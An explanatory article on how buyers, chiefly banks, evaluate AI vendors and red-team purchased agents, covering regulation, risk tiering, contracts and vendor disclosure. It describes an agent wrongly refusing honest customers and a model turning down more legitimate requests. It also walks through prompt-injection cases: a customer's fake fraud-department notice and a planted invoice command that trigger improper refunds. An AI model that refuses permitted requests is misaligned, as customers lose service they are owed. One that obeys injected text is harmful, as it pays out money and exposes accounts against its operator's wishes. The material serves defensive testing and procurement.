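# Evaluating AI vendors and testing their systems adversarially before deployment

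## What vendor evaluation and adversarial testing are

Vendor evaluation is an organisation's full assessment of an outside company (the vendor) and its AI product, both before buying the product and for as long as the organisation uses it. Adversarial testing, or red teaming, is a deliberate search for inputs or situations that make a system fail. The two belong together because most organisations that use AI buy a model, or a product that contains one, and must judge it even though they mostly cannot inspect its data, code and internal workings. The organisation that buys and uses the system is the buyer, which European Union law calls the deployer.

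Surveys of financial firms show how common this position is. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 63% of firms ran internal workflows on outside companies' foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others adapt to particular tasks. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority conducted a smaller British survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), which about 100 firms completed. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网财经 relayed its figures from the *Financial Times* in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood those systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the vendor's own safety assurances. The 24% is probably too high, because firms assessed themselves and few have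 a reason to understate their understanding to a regulator.

### The supply chain

A hypothetical bank buys a customer-service agent, an AI system that takes actions as well as producing text. A software company built the agent on another company's language model. The agent reads customers' messages, looks up their accounts and can issue refunds of up to $200. Such a purchase would be ordinary. Customer support was the leading customer-facing use of AI in the Cambridge survey, with 74% of firms at least piloting it, and half of the 143 vendors who answered a question about autonomy sold products that can act without waiting for a person's approval.

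Four parties stand along the chain, and each sees and controls a different piece of it.

| Party | In the example | What it can usually see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The company behind the language model | The model's internals, its training data, its own test results | The model and its built-in safeguards |
| Product builder | The software company | Its own code and instructions, and what goes into and comes out of the model | The instructions, the connected tools, the filters, the choice of model |
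| Buyer | The bank | The agent's behaviour, the bank's own records, whatever the vendor discloses | The agent's permissions, the refund limit, the checks by staff |
| User | The customer | One conversation | The words typed into it |

The software company is a vendor to the bank and a buyer from the model developer. The bank has black-box access to the agent, meaning it can send inputs and see outputs but cannot inspect the model's internals, data or training. The software company often has only black-box access to the model too, unless it chose a model with published weights (the numbers that training produces) and runs it on its own machines. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers hold the data, logs and access that a serious evaluation needs, while the organisations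 that adopt AI rarely get that information, even though their uses call for testing where the system is used.

The model developer, in turn, does not know the bank's refund policy and has probably never seen the database that the agent consults, so a good result for the model leaves much of the product untested. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reserves "AI system" for a model placed in an application and "AI model" for the components apart from any deployment. The distinction matters in an example from Kalkar and colleagues, where a company uses one model both to draft emails and to screen job applicants, and perhaps only the screening warrants an outside evaluation.

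A model's name does not fully identify the system a buyer is getting. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that Anthropic's Claude comes in several families, versions and modes, and that people reach it through a website, through a programming interface or inside other companies' products. A bank that knows only that its agent "runs on Claude" does not know which family, version or mode it has bought.

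The supply chain also extends further back than the model developer. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, writing in the Cambridge report, divide it into five layers: chips and other hardware, cloud services, training data, foundation models, and the applications that people use. They note that five providers supply more than 80% of the foundation models that the survey's respondents use. Two rival products on the bank's shortlist may well rest on the same model, and a problem with that model could make both fail at once.

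### Two meanings of "third party"

The phrase "third party" has two incompatible meanings in writing on this subject. In risk management, it means the vendor. The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, which three American bank regulators issued together, applies the term to any business arrangement between a bank and another entity, with or without a contract or payment. A bank that uses a third party keeps the same legal duties as if it did the work itself. In AI evaluation, the phrase means an outside tester. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses it for assessors outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system.

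Some documents use "third party" in both senses. The American regulators count independent consultants among a bank's third parties, then a few pages later advise banks to consider certification by "independent third parties", meaning assessors. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that the central bank of the United Arab Emirates requires a yearly cybersecurity review of "third-party AI providers", meaning vendors. Elsewhere it counts the rules that admit an "independent third party", meaning an evaluator. The terms "vendor" and "independent evaluator" avoid this confusion. An independent evaluator is a body, neither vendor nor buyer, that tests or audits the system.

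An evaluating body's independence depends on who hired it, and writers describe it on a scale of first, second and third parties. In first-party evaluation, the usual kind, the software company tests its own agent. Of 136 provisions in the twenty-jurisdiction study, 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow an independent evaluator, with some counted in both groups because they offer a choice.

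Writers define second-party evaluation differently. For Longpre and colleagues, the second party is a contracted evaluator, such as a security firm that the software company pays to examine the agent. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the other side of a contract, or someone that side hires, so the bank carries out a second-party audit when it checks that the agent meets the contract's terms. Raji, Xu and colleagues add that some people would call the vendor's paid security firm a third party, although its fee may disqualify it as external oversight. On both definitions, third-party evaluation is done by people the system's provider does not control. Longpre and colleagues say its advantages are freedom from conflicts of interest and a much larger pool of possible testers.

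Authors use the labels differently, so a bank that receives a "third-party test report" should ask who chose the testers, who paid them and who could stop publication. Kalkar and colleagues find that the large model developers now decide most of these matters themselves, even when they use outside testers.

### Reliability, robustness and resilience

Buyers want to know whether a product will work, which depends on at least three properties, and one can be present without another. Reliability is doing the intended task correctly and consistently under the expected conditions. Robustness is continuing to behave acceptably when inputs are unusual or hostile. Resilience is the combined ability of the organisation and the system to detect, contain and recover from a failure. American bank regulators use "operational resilience" in much the same way, to mean the ability to operate through a disruption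 and recover from it.

Suppose the bank's agent settles 990 of 1,000 ordinary refund requests correctly. If the bank can accept ten errors, the agent is reliable. Then a customer pastes in a paragraph that imitates a notice from the bank's fraud department, and the agent pays out $200 that the bank does not owe. The first 1,000 requests did not reveal this weakness because none of them contained such a paragraph. Conversely, an agent that turns down every fraudulent request, but also turns down one honest customer in five, is robust against fraud but handles ordinary requests poorly.

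Even when an agent has neither fault, customers get no help if the model developer's service stops and the bank has already let go the staff who used to answer messages. Resilience can also make up for some lack of robustness. The $200 limit caps the cost of each bad refund but not the number of refunds, so 500 of them overnight would cost the bank $100,000. A ceiling of $5,000 a day on total refunds, with an alert to a member of staff, would stop the same attack after 25 refunds, even though the agent would be just as easy to fool.

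### How adversarial tests differ from other tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, scored the same way for every model. It lets a buyer compare products, but it wasn't designed with the bank in mind. An acceptance test checks the product on the buyer's own ordinary cases, against pass marks set beforehand. For example, the bank might take 500 past refund requests and require the right decision on at least 490. Benchmarks mostly measure reliability, and acceptance tests measure it almost exclusively.

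A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system. The bank's testers would look for a stolen password that still works, or a flaw in the web page that exposes the account database. In an adversarial test of the agent, the tester may instead log in as an ordinary customer and try to persuade the agent to give a refund that the policy forbids. If this works, the agent has used access the bank gave it to do something the bank did not want. Every password and permission has still worked as intended, so a clean penetration test is weak evidence about an agent's behaviour.

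These categories overlap in practice. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) likens red teaming to acceptance testing because neither can anticipate every problem before release. But acceptance testers use a fair sample of normal business to estimate how often the agent will err. Adversarial testers look for the worst cases, so the number of failures they find is weak evidence of how often customers will encounter one.

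### Where red teaming comes from

Majumdar and colleagues trace the term to the Prussian army, which in 1812 adopted a tabletop war game with blue pieces for its own forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the American government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. After the attacks of September 2001, the Pentagon set up permanent red teams to challenge its planners' assumptions, as much to counter groupthink as to prepare for an enemy.

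Computer security adopted the idea in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency had independent teams imitate attackers against classified systems. Over the following decades, the work expanded from technical break-ins to include entering buildings and sending deceptive emails to staff. AI companies later borrowed the term "red teaming". When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term unless they had a military or security background. Within a year, DEF CON, a hacker conference, had hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

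The term "red teaming" became less precise as people applied it to AI. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) reported on a workshop where researchers, officials and companies agreed that no best practices yet existed. To many people, an AI red team is a group that prompts a language model until it produces something forbidden. Others use the term for almost any measurement of what a model can do. Most of the workshop's participants thought that red teaming involves adversarial methods, but some practitioners disagree, arguing that the work now covers safety problems that involve no adversary.

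Majumdar and colleagues argue that testers concentrate on the model and neglect the people, software and institutions around it. They want red teaming to begin when someone proposes an AI system, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all, and to continue until the organisation retires the system. CSET makes a more modest case for broader testing, on the grounds that testing a language model alone will not reveal weaknesses that arise when it exchanges data with other services.

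Buyers have a strong reason to test the whole system. An improper refund requires a model that someone can mislead, a connection to the payment system and a policy that lets the payment through, and a test of the model covers only the first. But if "red teaming" meant any critical thinking about a project, a vendor could say it had "red-teamed" an agent after merely holding a meeting, and a bank would learn almost nothing from the claim. Defining the term as a deliberate search for failures in the whole system covers the improper refund and is specific enough for the bank to ask what the testers tried.

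Testers should base their attacks on a threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they want, what they can reach and how hard they will try. The bank's threat model might describe a customer with a normal login who wants money, can type anything and will spend an evening trying. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes the attack in response, as this customer probably would. The judge is the person or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of attack goals, that the judge counts as successes under a stated number of tries. The choice between attempts and goals matters because a tester who tries ten goals ten times each, and reaches three of them once each, has a rate of 3% by attempts and 30% by goals.

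Prompt injection is an attack specific to systems that read text and act on it. The attacker hides instructions in material the AI system reads, to make it act against its user or operator. A language model receives both the bank's instructions and a customer's message as text, and may follow a command in the message as if the bank had written it. A fraudster could also plant a command in an invoice that an honest customer forwards to the agent.

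## Who is responsible for a purchased AI system

When a bank's AI agent refuses a refund that the bank owes, the customer complains to the bank. The bank cannot excuse the refusal by pointing out that a software company built the agent or that another company trained the model. Its contract with the vendor can split the cost of a failure between them, but the bank still answers to its customers and regulators. It therefore has to decide how thoroughly to check each system it buys, and secure the rights it needs from the vendor to do so.

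### What American regulators ask of banks

In 2011, long before banks began buying language models, American regulators published guidance on model risk, the potential for harm from decisions based on a model's output. Three agencies replaced it on April 17, 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). The new guidance defines a model as a complex method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates, such as credit scores. Banks should validate such models, normally before first use, by checking that they perform as expected and finding their limits. If a business need is too urgent to wait, the agencies suggest restricting the model's use or monitoring it more closely until it is validated.

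The agencies accept that a vendor may withhold the code, data or methodology that a bank would have for its own model. They still want the bank, or an outside party, to validate the product. This includes learning about the model's design, development data and performance, and later comparing its outputs with real outcomes. For example, a bank that buys a fraud-scoring product with a secret formula can run last year's payments through it and count how many known frauds and how many legitimate payments it flags, without seeing the code. But this test shows little about why the product works, or whether it will still work once fraudsters change their habits, so continued monitoring matters even more for a bought model than for one the bank built.

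SR 26-2 is not enforceable. The agencies write that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism, but in a footnote they reserve the power to act against violations of law and unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

Another footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave each bank's risk management to determine the controls. For the bank in the example, SR 26-2 therefore covers the fraud score, which is only a number, but not the agent, which can pay out money. When the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the guidance, it said in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies would soon ask for information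 about banks' use of AI, including the excluded kinds.

The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* supported the exclusion because the old framework suited language models badly, but objected that the agencies had put nothing in its place. It predicted that examiners would still ask how a bank tests its agents and who challenges the results. It also noted that the Government Accountability Office had judged the 2011 guidance to be legally a rule, despite its label. A bank may be taking a risk if it treats non-binding guidance as optional.

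On November 4, 2026, the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence*, which tells its examiners what they might ask. "Super intelligence" is the OCC's new term, taken from an executive order, for the technologies that American law calls artificial intelligence. The bulletin's framework has sixteen components and groups vendor risk, testing, documentation and internal audit under "assurance," meaning evidence that a bank's controls continue to work.

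According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), how widely, rigorously, often and independently a bank tests may depend on how material the use is. A bank may also adapt its validation when it relies on an outside company's model or on one that changes continuously, and may review its privacy arrangements when the model or its provider changes. The agent could meet all of these conditions. If the developer replaces the model in March, the bank's January validation no longer describes the product its customers use.

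The OCC's supervisory framework sets no expectations for banks. Examiners may use it, but Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks need not assess themselves against it. This is slightly awkward for banks, because examiners may ask them questions based on a document they have no duty to follow. Morrison Foerster treats the framework as a guide to what examiners may consider, which seems sensible. A bank that cannot explain how it tested an agent with access to customers' accounts would have trouble in an examination even without the framework.

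Guidance on outside suppliers applies to the agent more directly because it depends on the business relationship, not the type of technology. The current version dates from 2023. Four agencies proposed a replacement on September 11, 2026, as announced in the Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026). They later extended the comment deadline from November 16 to December 16, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). As of early December, the replacement is still a proposal, and the agencies will withdraw the 2023 guidance only when they finalize the new version.

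The proposal would give banks more discretion. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains that the proposal omits the 2023 lists of factors to consider in contract negotiations and monitoring, and that examiners would consider a bank's "reasonable judgment" about risk. If a young technology company cannot share information a bank requests, the bank could decide that other factors make up for the gap. Banks could also check vendors together, for example through a consortium, which would help small banks that want the same product. Like the 2023 guidance, the new text would be non-binding, and banks would remain liable for what their suppliers do when carrying out regulated banking activities.

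The proposal also changes which vendors deserve the closest attention. The 2023 guidance focuses on "critical activities", which include those with a significant effect on customers. The new category, "higher-risk" relationships, covers those whose disruption could cause a non-trivial violation of law or, with material likelihood, material harm to the bank's finances. Both tests fit an agent poorly. An agent that wrongly refuses one honest customer in five has a large effect on customers, but it may break no law and will hardly threaten the bank's finances. The agent is also running all day, so nothing has been disrupted in the ordinary sense. A bank that looked closely only at "higher-risk" vendors could overlook the vendor of this agent.

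### Sorting purchases by risk

A bank may use hundreds of AI products and can't examine them all in depth. Risk tiering means sorting them into levels of risk and matching the scrutiny to the level. The OCC suggests considering the consequences of a failure, the transfer of agency (how much power to act the bank has given the system), and the degree of human oversight. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents.

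The $200 limit does not cap the number of refunds, so losses could be larger than it suggests. The agent can also look up accounts. If someone gets it to reveal another customer's balance and address, the bank cannot take the information back, whereas it may recover a mistaken payment. Morrison Foerster lists reversibility, data sensitivity and the scope of permissions among the factors a bank could weigh. By those factors, the agent's ability to read accounts may be more dangerous than its ability to issue refunds.

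An agent's power to act includes the power to refuse, because an agent that can turn down a claim without referring it to anyone is making decisions about customers' money, even when no money moves. The bank could reduce this power by letting the agent approve refunds but requiring it to send every refusal to a member of staff.

Human oversight takes two main forms. A human in the loop approves each action before it happens, while a human on the loop watches and can step in. The value of approval depends on the workload. If the agent handles 1,000 refund requests a day and one employee must approve them all in eight hours, the employee has about 29 seconds for each and will probably approve nearly everything. Spending two minutes on each request would take more than 33 hours a day, the work of over four full-time staff. A person who watches the daily total and can switch off refunds may protect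 the bank better, if the alert arrives in time and someone is on duty at night.

The bank can borrow its levels from American health care. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026), a voluntary guide from a coalition of hospitals, manufacturers, insurers and others, has four levels. Low-impact tools, such as email autocomplete, make errors that users easily notice and correct. At the medium level, people review every output. High-impact systems, such as fraud detection that automatically denies claims, substantially influence important clinical or financial decisions. Critical systems can cause death, serious harm or a catastrophe for the whole organisation. Four versions of the bank's product would rank roughly as follows.

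| Version of the product | Worst plausible failure | Power to act | Human oversight | Likely level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests the next word to staff | An awkward sentence | None | Staff write the message | Low |
| Drafts replies to customers | A wrong answer that staff overlook | None | Staff approve every reply | Medium |
| Reads accounts and settles refunds up to $200 | Leaked account details, repeated false refunds, honest customers refused | Pays and refuses | Staff watch totals and can intervene | High |
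| Can also freeze any account | Thousands of customers lose access to their money at once | Pays, refuses and freezes | Staff learn of errors from complaints | Critical |

All four versions could run on the same language model, so the tier depends on how the model is used, and a vendor cannot assign one to its product in general. The boundary between medium and high is also easy to abuse. A department that wants a quick purchase can promise that staff will review everything, get the lighter assessment, and then let the reviews lapse. A safer method is to rate the agent first as if no one reviewed its work, then lower the rating only for checks that the bank has funded and tested.

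The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends basic questions for every AI vendor, a fuller assessment at the medium and high levels, and a comprehensive one at the critical level. The refund agent's high rating would justify an acceptance test, an adversarial test and a negotiated contract, while the word-prediction tool might need only a short questionnaire. The bank should repeat this process whenever the agent's permissions change. Someone can quickly raise the refund limit from $200 to $2,000 on a settings page, which multiplies the maximum loss from each successful attack by ten.

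### Duties under European law

The European Union has put more of this division into law. Its AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, from the deployer, or buyer. Most of the duties apply to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as judging a person's creditworthiness. Before selling a system for such a use, the provider must manage its risks, control the quality of its training data, document it, design it so that people can oversee it, and make it appropriately accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks. The provider must also complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets these requirements.

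Under the EU AI Act, the deployer has lighter duties than the provider. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months and report serious incidents. The Act does not require the deployer to test the system adversarially, so a European bank that did only what the Act requires would depend on the provider for the system's robustness.

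An agent that only answers questions and settles small refunds is probably outside the high-risk list, though the Act would still require its provider to ensure that customers know they are dealing with an AI system. A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. If the bank began to use the agent to decide who gets a loan, it would therefore have to document and assess a system that it cannot fully inspect. The original provider must help with information and access, unless it has clearly said that nobody may convert its system to a high-risk use. The bank should check for such a statement before it expands what it uses the agent for.

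The duties for listed high-risk uses were originally due to take effect in August 2026. A blog post on AI in banking, *Two Regulators Blinked. The Agent Fleet Did Not*, reports that the Council and the European Parliament reached a political agreement on May 7, 2026 to defer them until December 2027. On that timetable, a bank that buys a credit-scoring product now could use it for about a year before the Act's main protections apply. Until then, it would have to get comparable assurances through its contract.

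### The health sector's guide, phase by phase

European law assigns duties but does not specify what a buyer should do first. The Health Sector Coordinating Council arranges the work in seven phases, numbered zero to six, and little in the sequence is specific to hospitals.

In Phase 0, before any vendor is involved, the buyer writes down the problem, asks whether it needs AI, assigns an impact level and sets criteria for success. For the bank, a web form with fixed rules might settle most refunds under $200, and customers could not change its decisions through persuasion. If the bank still prefers the agent, it has recorded what the agent must do better than the form.

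In Phase 1, the buyer investigates the vendor. The buyer starts with ordinary checks on finances and security, then asks about training data, protection against prompt injection, past failures and the vendor's own suppliers. The Council also wants buyers to investigate products they already own, because routine updates to devices and record systems have brought AI features into hospitals without anyone assessing them. A bank has the same problem when its messaging software gains an AI assistant through an update.

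Phase 2 covers the contract. In phase 3, the buyer connects the system to its existing systems, trains staff and prepares for launch. The Council calls this one of the riskiest periods because a product may behave differently with the buyer's data than it did in the vendor's demonstration. It recommends setting acceptance test requirements in advance, testing the system outside live operations, and working out how someone might attack it at each point where it connects to other systems. For the refund agent, those points include the customer's message, any attached document, the account database and the payment system.

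Phases 4, 5 and 6 cover monitoring, incident response and retirement of the system. The bank signs the contract in phase 2, before doing most of its own testing in phase 3, so it must either test a trial version before signing or have a contract that lets it withdraw if the agent fails.

### Contract terms that make later testing possible

A bank has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract. SR 26-2 does not list contract terms, and the proposed guidance on outside suppliers would remove the list that banks have had since 2023. The health guide has a long, specific list of terms to request, but a small buyer may be offered only the vendor's standard contract. The Health Sector Coordinating Council itself counts one-sided contracts among the sector's problems.

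The bank's testers need written permission before they start, because AI companies' standard terms often prohibit attempts to get around a model's safeguards, which adversarial testing involves. Without it, they could break the contract or lose access halfway through. The permission should state who may test, by what methods, and on which copy of the system. It must also cover the model developer's service, because attacks on the agent pass through to that service and the software company cannot waive the developer's rules. The Council asks for a separate test environment, which would let testers attempt false refunds without moving real money. The results apply to the live agent only if the copy has the same model, instructions, filters and permissions.

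The guide also lists the confidentiality of test results as a matter to negotiate. A vendor can reasonably want to keep an unfixed weakness secret. But the bank needs exceptions for its regulator and for any independent evaluator it hires to repeat the test, because a broad secrecy clause could prevent it from showing them a failure.

Audit rights let the bank see evidence it cannot get by questioning the agent, such as the vendor's security controls and test records. For an agent, the most useful evidence is a log of each message, each account it accessed and each payment it attempted. If the bank sees only the final replies, it might not learn that the agent accessed a stranger's account before refusing a request. If a vendor offers a certificate instead of an audit, the bank has to find out what the certificate covers.

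The bank needs notice of changes because an update can make its earlier test results unreliable. The Council suggests 30 days' notice for ordinary updates and 72 hours for security patches, along with release notes, a right to delay or reject updates, and help in returning to the earlier version. Thirty days is enough to repeat a substantial test, but 72 hours allows little more than an automated run of the most important cases, and delaying a security patch is also risky. The software company may not mention that it cannot keep a model running after the model's developer retires it, even if the bank has a right to reject updates. Some changes will arrive without notice whatever the contract requires, so the bank also needs its own ways to detect them.

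The guide's example deadline for reporting security incidents is 24 to 48 hours. Suppose another of the vendor's customers discovers a message that makes the agent pay false refunds, and the vendor takes 48 hours to warn the bank. If attackers obtain 500 refunds of $200 each night, the bank could lose $200,000 before it is warned. A daily limit of $5,000 would keep the loss to about $10,000. The contract should define an incident broadly enough to include this one, in which nobody stole a password or broke into a computer. The Council's wording covers model failures as well as data breaches.

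Terms on subcontractors extend these rights to the vendor's own suppliers. The guide recommends that vendors list every outside model, service and data source, report changes, and hold their suppliers to the same security and privacy requirements. It also proposes that the buyer be able to approve or reject particular subcontractors. The software company can probably agree to provide the list, but it may be unable to impose terms on a large model developer that sells to everyone on the same conditions. If so, the bank should at least know which promises bind only the software company.

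In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget told American federal agencies to seek similar terms. Its memorandum M-25-22 tells them to write AI contracts that let them monitor a system's performance and risks, and that require notice before a vendor adds new AI features. Vendors may not use non-public government data to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. These terms cover only vendors' government work and give a private bank no rights, but a bank can reasonably ask for the same terms from a vendor that has already accepted them.

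Liability terms decide who pays for losses, which is separate from who answers to the customer. The Council advises buyers to settle who is responsible for harm from AI errors and to make sure limits on liability protect both sides. The size of the limit matters most. If the vendor caps its liability at a year's fees of $60,000 and the agent causes $200,000 in losses, the bank bears at least $140,000 even when the vendor is entirely at fault. The bank may also struggle to prove fault if it has no logs or no right to see the vendor's tests.

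The last group of terms covers exit from the contract. The guide proposes at least 12 to 18 months' warning before a vendor discontinues a product, help moving to a replacement, and the return of data in a format that other systems can read, for example within 30 days of termination. The bank should also keep its test cases, results and conversation logs so that it can put a replacement through the same tests. The exit terms need a fallback plan to go with them, because a right to leave is little use if nobody at the bank can still process a refund by hand. If the vendor refuses the terms on testing or notice, the bank can still buy the product but give it less authority, letting the agent draft refund decisions while staff make them.

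## What vendors disclose about their systems

Before the bank signs a contract, the software company usually sends it documents about the agent. These take little effort to read and cover some matters the bank cannot test. But the company wants the sale, and it chooses how much detail to give. Four kinds of document are common.

| Document | Usual author | Subject | What it should show |
|---|---|---|---|
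| Questionnaire answers | Software company | The company's security and management practices | Which protective measures exist |
| Fact sheet | Software company | The product | Its purpose, data, test results and limits |
| Model card | Model developer | One model | How the developer made it, what it suits and how it performed in tests |
| System card | Model developer | A model together with the developer's own safeguards | What the model can do, how it behaved in safety tests and what protections surround it |

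The name "system card" can mislead a buyer because the card describes the model developer's system. The bank will find nothing in it about the refund agent's instructions, filters or connection to the payment system.

### A standard questionnaire

A standard questionnaire saves vendors from answering a different list for every customer and lets buyers compare vendors question by question. A current example is the *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026), which the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, released on June 23. Its 320 questions accompany a catalogue of 247 controls (policies, procedures and technical measures) in 18 domains (Bregkou, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, 2026). A company can use the questions to assess itself or to evaluate a vendor, according to the Alliance's *AICM and AI-CAIQ FAQ* (2025).

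The questionnaire sets out what each control requires, asks whether the company meets it, and leaves space for a justification and evidence. The Cloud Security Alliance's sample question, whether the company reviews its audit policies annually, has little to do with refunds. The Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) include controls more relevant to the agent, including one on filtering or blocking hostile inputs and another on setting security boundaries for agents. A vendor could answer "yes" to the first whether its filter catches a single well-known phrase or stops nearly every attack, so the bank learns more from the evidence than from the answer.

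The Alliance also assigns responsibility for the controls by role, including model provider, application provider and AI customer. If the software company marks the model provider's questions "not applicable", the bank still needs the model's developer to answer them.

Vendors can publish their answers in the Cloud Security Alliance's public registry. According to the Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*, vendors at Level 1 assess themselves without an outside audit, though they can have software check their answers and earn a badge. The same page calls one of the results "Level 1 certification", which a hurried buyer could mistake for an auditor's approval. Level 2 does require an outside assessment.

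The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for AI Hub* (2025), which covers a product for insurers, shows what a buyer might find in the registry. It opens with the claim that AI Hub "delivers measurable business value". The self-assessment dates from November 2025 and uses version 1.0.2 of the questionnaire, so a buyer who relied on it after June 2026 would be reading answers to an older set of questions, about a product that may have changed since.

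### What system cards add

Large model developers publish far more detail than most software companies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is 319 pages long. Some of the tests in such cards are directly relevant to the bank's purchase. For Claude Sonnet 5, an earlier choice of model, Anthropic reported better resistance to prompt injection than Sonnet 4.6. It also reported that Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably but turned down more legitimate ones. That trade-off would matter to a bank worried about the model refusing honest customers, although Anthropic measured it on computer-security tasks.

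Results in a system card depend on how the developer set up the model. In Anthropic's standard safety tests, Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It did better on claude.ai, Anthropic's website, where Anthropic adds safety instructions. The software company writes its own instructions for the refund agent, so the bank cannot assume the agent has the same protection. The bank should ask which of the developer's safeguards apply when other companies build on its models.

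### The GovAI FactSheet study

American local governments have tried to get product-level detail from smaller vendors. According to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*, companies were hesitant to answer when the city's privacy staff asked about privacy and data use. Other agencies had the same trouble. About 50 of them met in November 2023, and in March 2024 the resulting GovAI Coalition published a fact sheet for vendors to complete.

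Most questions in the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* are open-ended, so vendors can write whatever they like in response. The coalition asks vendors what data they used to test the system, under what conditions, which metrics they use, and how the system currently scores. It also asks whether customers can keep an old model after an update and what makes errors more likely.

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines 39 sheets completed by vendors, each with answers to 23 prompts. The team, mostly from Carnegie Mellon University, also interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies, for about 20 hours in total. Two researchers scored the sheets separately and then settled their disagreements. They used a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, on which 1 means minimal disclosure,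 2 partial and 3 substantive. The scale measures openness, so a vendor could earn a 3 by fully describing a poor product.

Vendors did best on intended use and its limits, where 16 of the 39 sheets got the top score. On training data, seven sheets got the top score, ten the middle one and 22 the lowest. On performance, no sheet got the top score, and 21 gave no results.

| Score | Training data | Performance |
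|---|---|---|
| 1 | Datasets "collected with proprietary methods" | "High accuracy", according to internal tests and customer feedback |
| 2 | Webpages that the vendor's government customers had published | 79.5% precision, against a target of 90% |
| 3 | A random sample of text from free accounts, with identifying details removed | No sheet scored 3 |

Of the 21 sheets without results, 18 mentioned a metric but gave no number for it. Other vendors gave an overall score from data they described only as "internal" or "proprietary". No vendor reported a result on a publicly available dataset, so agencies could not use the sheets to compare two products on the same test.

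The vendor that reported 79.5% did not disclose how many questions it had asked or where they came from. But it explained roughly what it was measuring and admitted that it had missed its own target, so an agency can ask it specific questions. When asked about performance, another vendor cited a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". Buyers care about time saved, but an agent can save time while doing its job badly, for example by refusing every refund within two seconds.

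The sample could overstate or understate how much vendors disclose. These vendors had joined an effort to promote disclosure, so others may disclose less. But many of the sheets are public, and a vendor may tell a serious customer more in private. The study is therefore good evidence of what vendors write on a form that competitors can read, but weaker evidence of what a bank could learn under a confidentiality agreement.

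### Why the answers are thin

Vendors gave the researchers several reasons. Many saw the sheet as advertising, because the coalition publishes completed sheets in a searchable registry where potential customers may first learn of the product. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. Vendors also feared that competitors would obtain their answers through public-records laws, and one described its methods as "our edge". Many had built their products on another company's model and had never seen the training data, so they could not describe it.

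Some agency interviewees asked for details of training data and possible bias, while one did not care about the programming and wanted to know how the product would solve the agency's problem. Both sides acknowledged that agencies may lack the expertise to interpret a detailed answer. The coalition mainly checks that sheets are complete and leaves each government to judge the technical claims. A vendor therefore has little to gain from a precise answer and may lose a sale by admitting a weakness.

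A private bank can remove one obstacle to disclosure by promising confidentiality, since public-records laws don't generally apply to its files. It can also discourage vague answers by telling every bidder that it will disregard performance claims without numbers. Information that the model developer withholds is harder to get, because the software company cannot pass it on.

### Disclosure as the start of a conversation

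Kuehnert and colleagues advise agencies to use the sheets to begin a conversation, and advise the coalition not to certify a product's quality from its sheet alone. One vendor, for example, wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process". An agency can't judge that answer, but it can ask who reviews what, how long the reviews take and how often the reviewers overrule the system. An agency employee recalled a vendor that gave an imperfect answer because it felt safe in the relationship and knew the question was not a trap.

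In techbetter's *New research*, Ravit Dotan, one of the study's co-authors, tells agencies to judge a vendor's sheet by whether it is informative enough to start a discussion. This is sensible for a first meeting but rather generous to vendors as a general standard, because an agency can have that discussion and sign a contract with the important questions still unanswered. A vendor can also be friendly without being competent. The researchers expect agencies to need independent audits, trial runs or system tests as well.

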